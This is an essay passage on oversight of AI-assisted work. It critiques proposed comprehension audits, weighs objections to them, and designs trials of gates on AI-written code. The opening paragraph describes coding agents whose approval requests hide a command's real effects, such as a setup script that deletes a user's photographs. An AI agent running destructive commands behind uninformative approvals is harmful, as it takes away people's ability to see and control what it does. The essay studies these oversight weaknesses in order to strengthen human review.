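The most serious failure occurs when neither the person nor the examiner can see the important fact, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Agents create a similar problem when an approval request shows a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classed 31 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files as cases of uninformative approval. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Someone could explain the command correctly and not know that it would delete their photographs.

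A tool could run the command on a copy of the files, list the changes, and ask about them. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. But copying takes time and storage, and a trial run can't safely reproduce every outside effect, such as an email to a customer. For larger systems, examiners should draw questions from incidents and tests as well as documentation. Even then, they can only ask about behaviour that somebody has discovered or thought to look for.

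### Objections to comprehension audits

An oral audit avoids some of these failures because an expert can ask follow-up questions and notice evasive answers. The most common objection is likely to be the staff time it takes. Meetings would take up most of the 150 staff hours that Bodkin and colleagues estimate for their trial. They accept that the method needs scarce experts and may be hard to extend beyond the leading AI companies.

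The audits probably take more time than just the hours spent in meetings. If any piece of work may be audited, people have to understand all of it, including the parts they would otherwise have left to AI. The audits are meant to have this effect, but gaining that understanding could take far longer than the meetings. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to change behaviour in this way, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

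Audits could become a bottleneck even if auditors examine only a few contributions. Human review is already under strain. Michels and colleagues cite data from software teams in which the time spent on code review rose by 441 per cent, and Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that review could come to limit the pace of AI development. Bodkin and colleagues don't name this objection, but they limit both the number of audits and the time each unit must give to them. A company that accepts the purpose of the audits will see some delay as a sign that they are working, but one in a close race with competitors may try to weaken them. Bodkin and colleagues recognise this danger and think rules binding all the competing companies would be the best protection.

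People might also rehearse their answers. Bodkin and colleagues propose giving short notice, banning AI-generated answers, and letting auditors depart from their agenda to follow up anything that sounds rehearsed. These measures are sensible, but even without personal penalties, people still have a reason to rehearse because a failure can halt their team's project. With an AI tutor, a few days' notice might also be enough to learn a good deal.

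Auditors may fall behind the work they examine, even if they spend months inside the company. Bodkin and colleagues want them trained like new technical staff. They also want auditors to rotate between teams, which protects their independence but regularly replaces people who know the project with newcomers. In the proposed trial, auditors would have about two weeks to learn how the company works.

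That trial would also leave the main question open. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a finding of no gaps could mean either that the staff understand their work well or that the audits can't detect gaps. One way to tell which would be to include impostors who had never worked on the project and had only a few days to study it. If they passed as often as the real team, the audits would not be measuring understanding of the work.

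The proposed requirement that two auditors agree on at least 90 per cent of their ratings for each topic is also a weak success criterion. If each auditor passed 95 per cent of topics at random, they would agree 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The trial should therefore measure how far agreement exceeds chance, or report separately how often auditors agree on failures.

### How to run a decisive trial

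A better trial of a gate on AI-written code would randomly assign experienced developers to three groups, all using the same coding agent. The first group would merge the agent's code freely, and the second would have to pass a gate. The third would answer no questions but would have to keep each change open for as long as people typically spend at the gate. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the questions help beyond giving developers extra time with the code.

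A study should mainly measure whether people can find faults and predict what the software will do in situations they haven't seen. To avoid giving hints, someone who hasn't seen the gate's questions should choose the faults. Some faults should involve topics the gate covered, and others should not. Participants should attempt some repairs with an agent and some without, because a benefit that appears only without the agent may matter little to a company that always uses one.

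Trials of comprehension gates could borrow precautions from earlier experiments. Oertel and colleagues initially told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that they wouldn't study the code unusually hard. Balepur and colleagues gave a background quiz first so that researchers could account for differences in skill. A gate trial should also record the time spent, attempts to bypass the gate, and whether explanations become shorter or emptier over several weeks.

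The test should be repeated after a month and again after a software update. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that students who used AI remembered less of their code at the end of a session, and that the gap was the same 48 hours later. Those students were recalling code, so the result may not apply to predictions, and two days is short compared with the life of most software.

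Such a trial would need many more people than Sankaranarayanan's. Suppose 40 per cent of one group repairs a fault and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. The approximate number needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.4)² = 94.1, rounded up to 95.

Three groups would require 285 people, or 357 if a fifth of them missed the later test. Detecting a rise from 40 to only 50 per cent would take 385 people per group.

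A large company could make this cheaper by randomly assigning changes, rather than people, to the gate. Researchers could then compare how well the same developers later handled faults in gated and ungated changes. This design could underestimate the benefit, because what a developer learned at one gate might help with other changes. It should still include changes that developers only have to read for a fixed time. If they handle faults in those as well as in the changes they had to explain, the company could replace the quiz with a fixed reading time.
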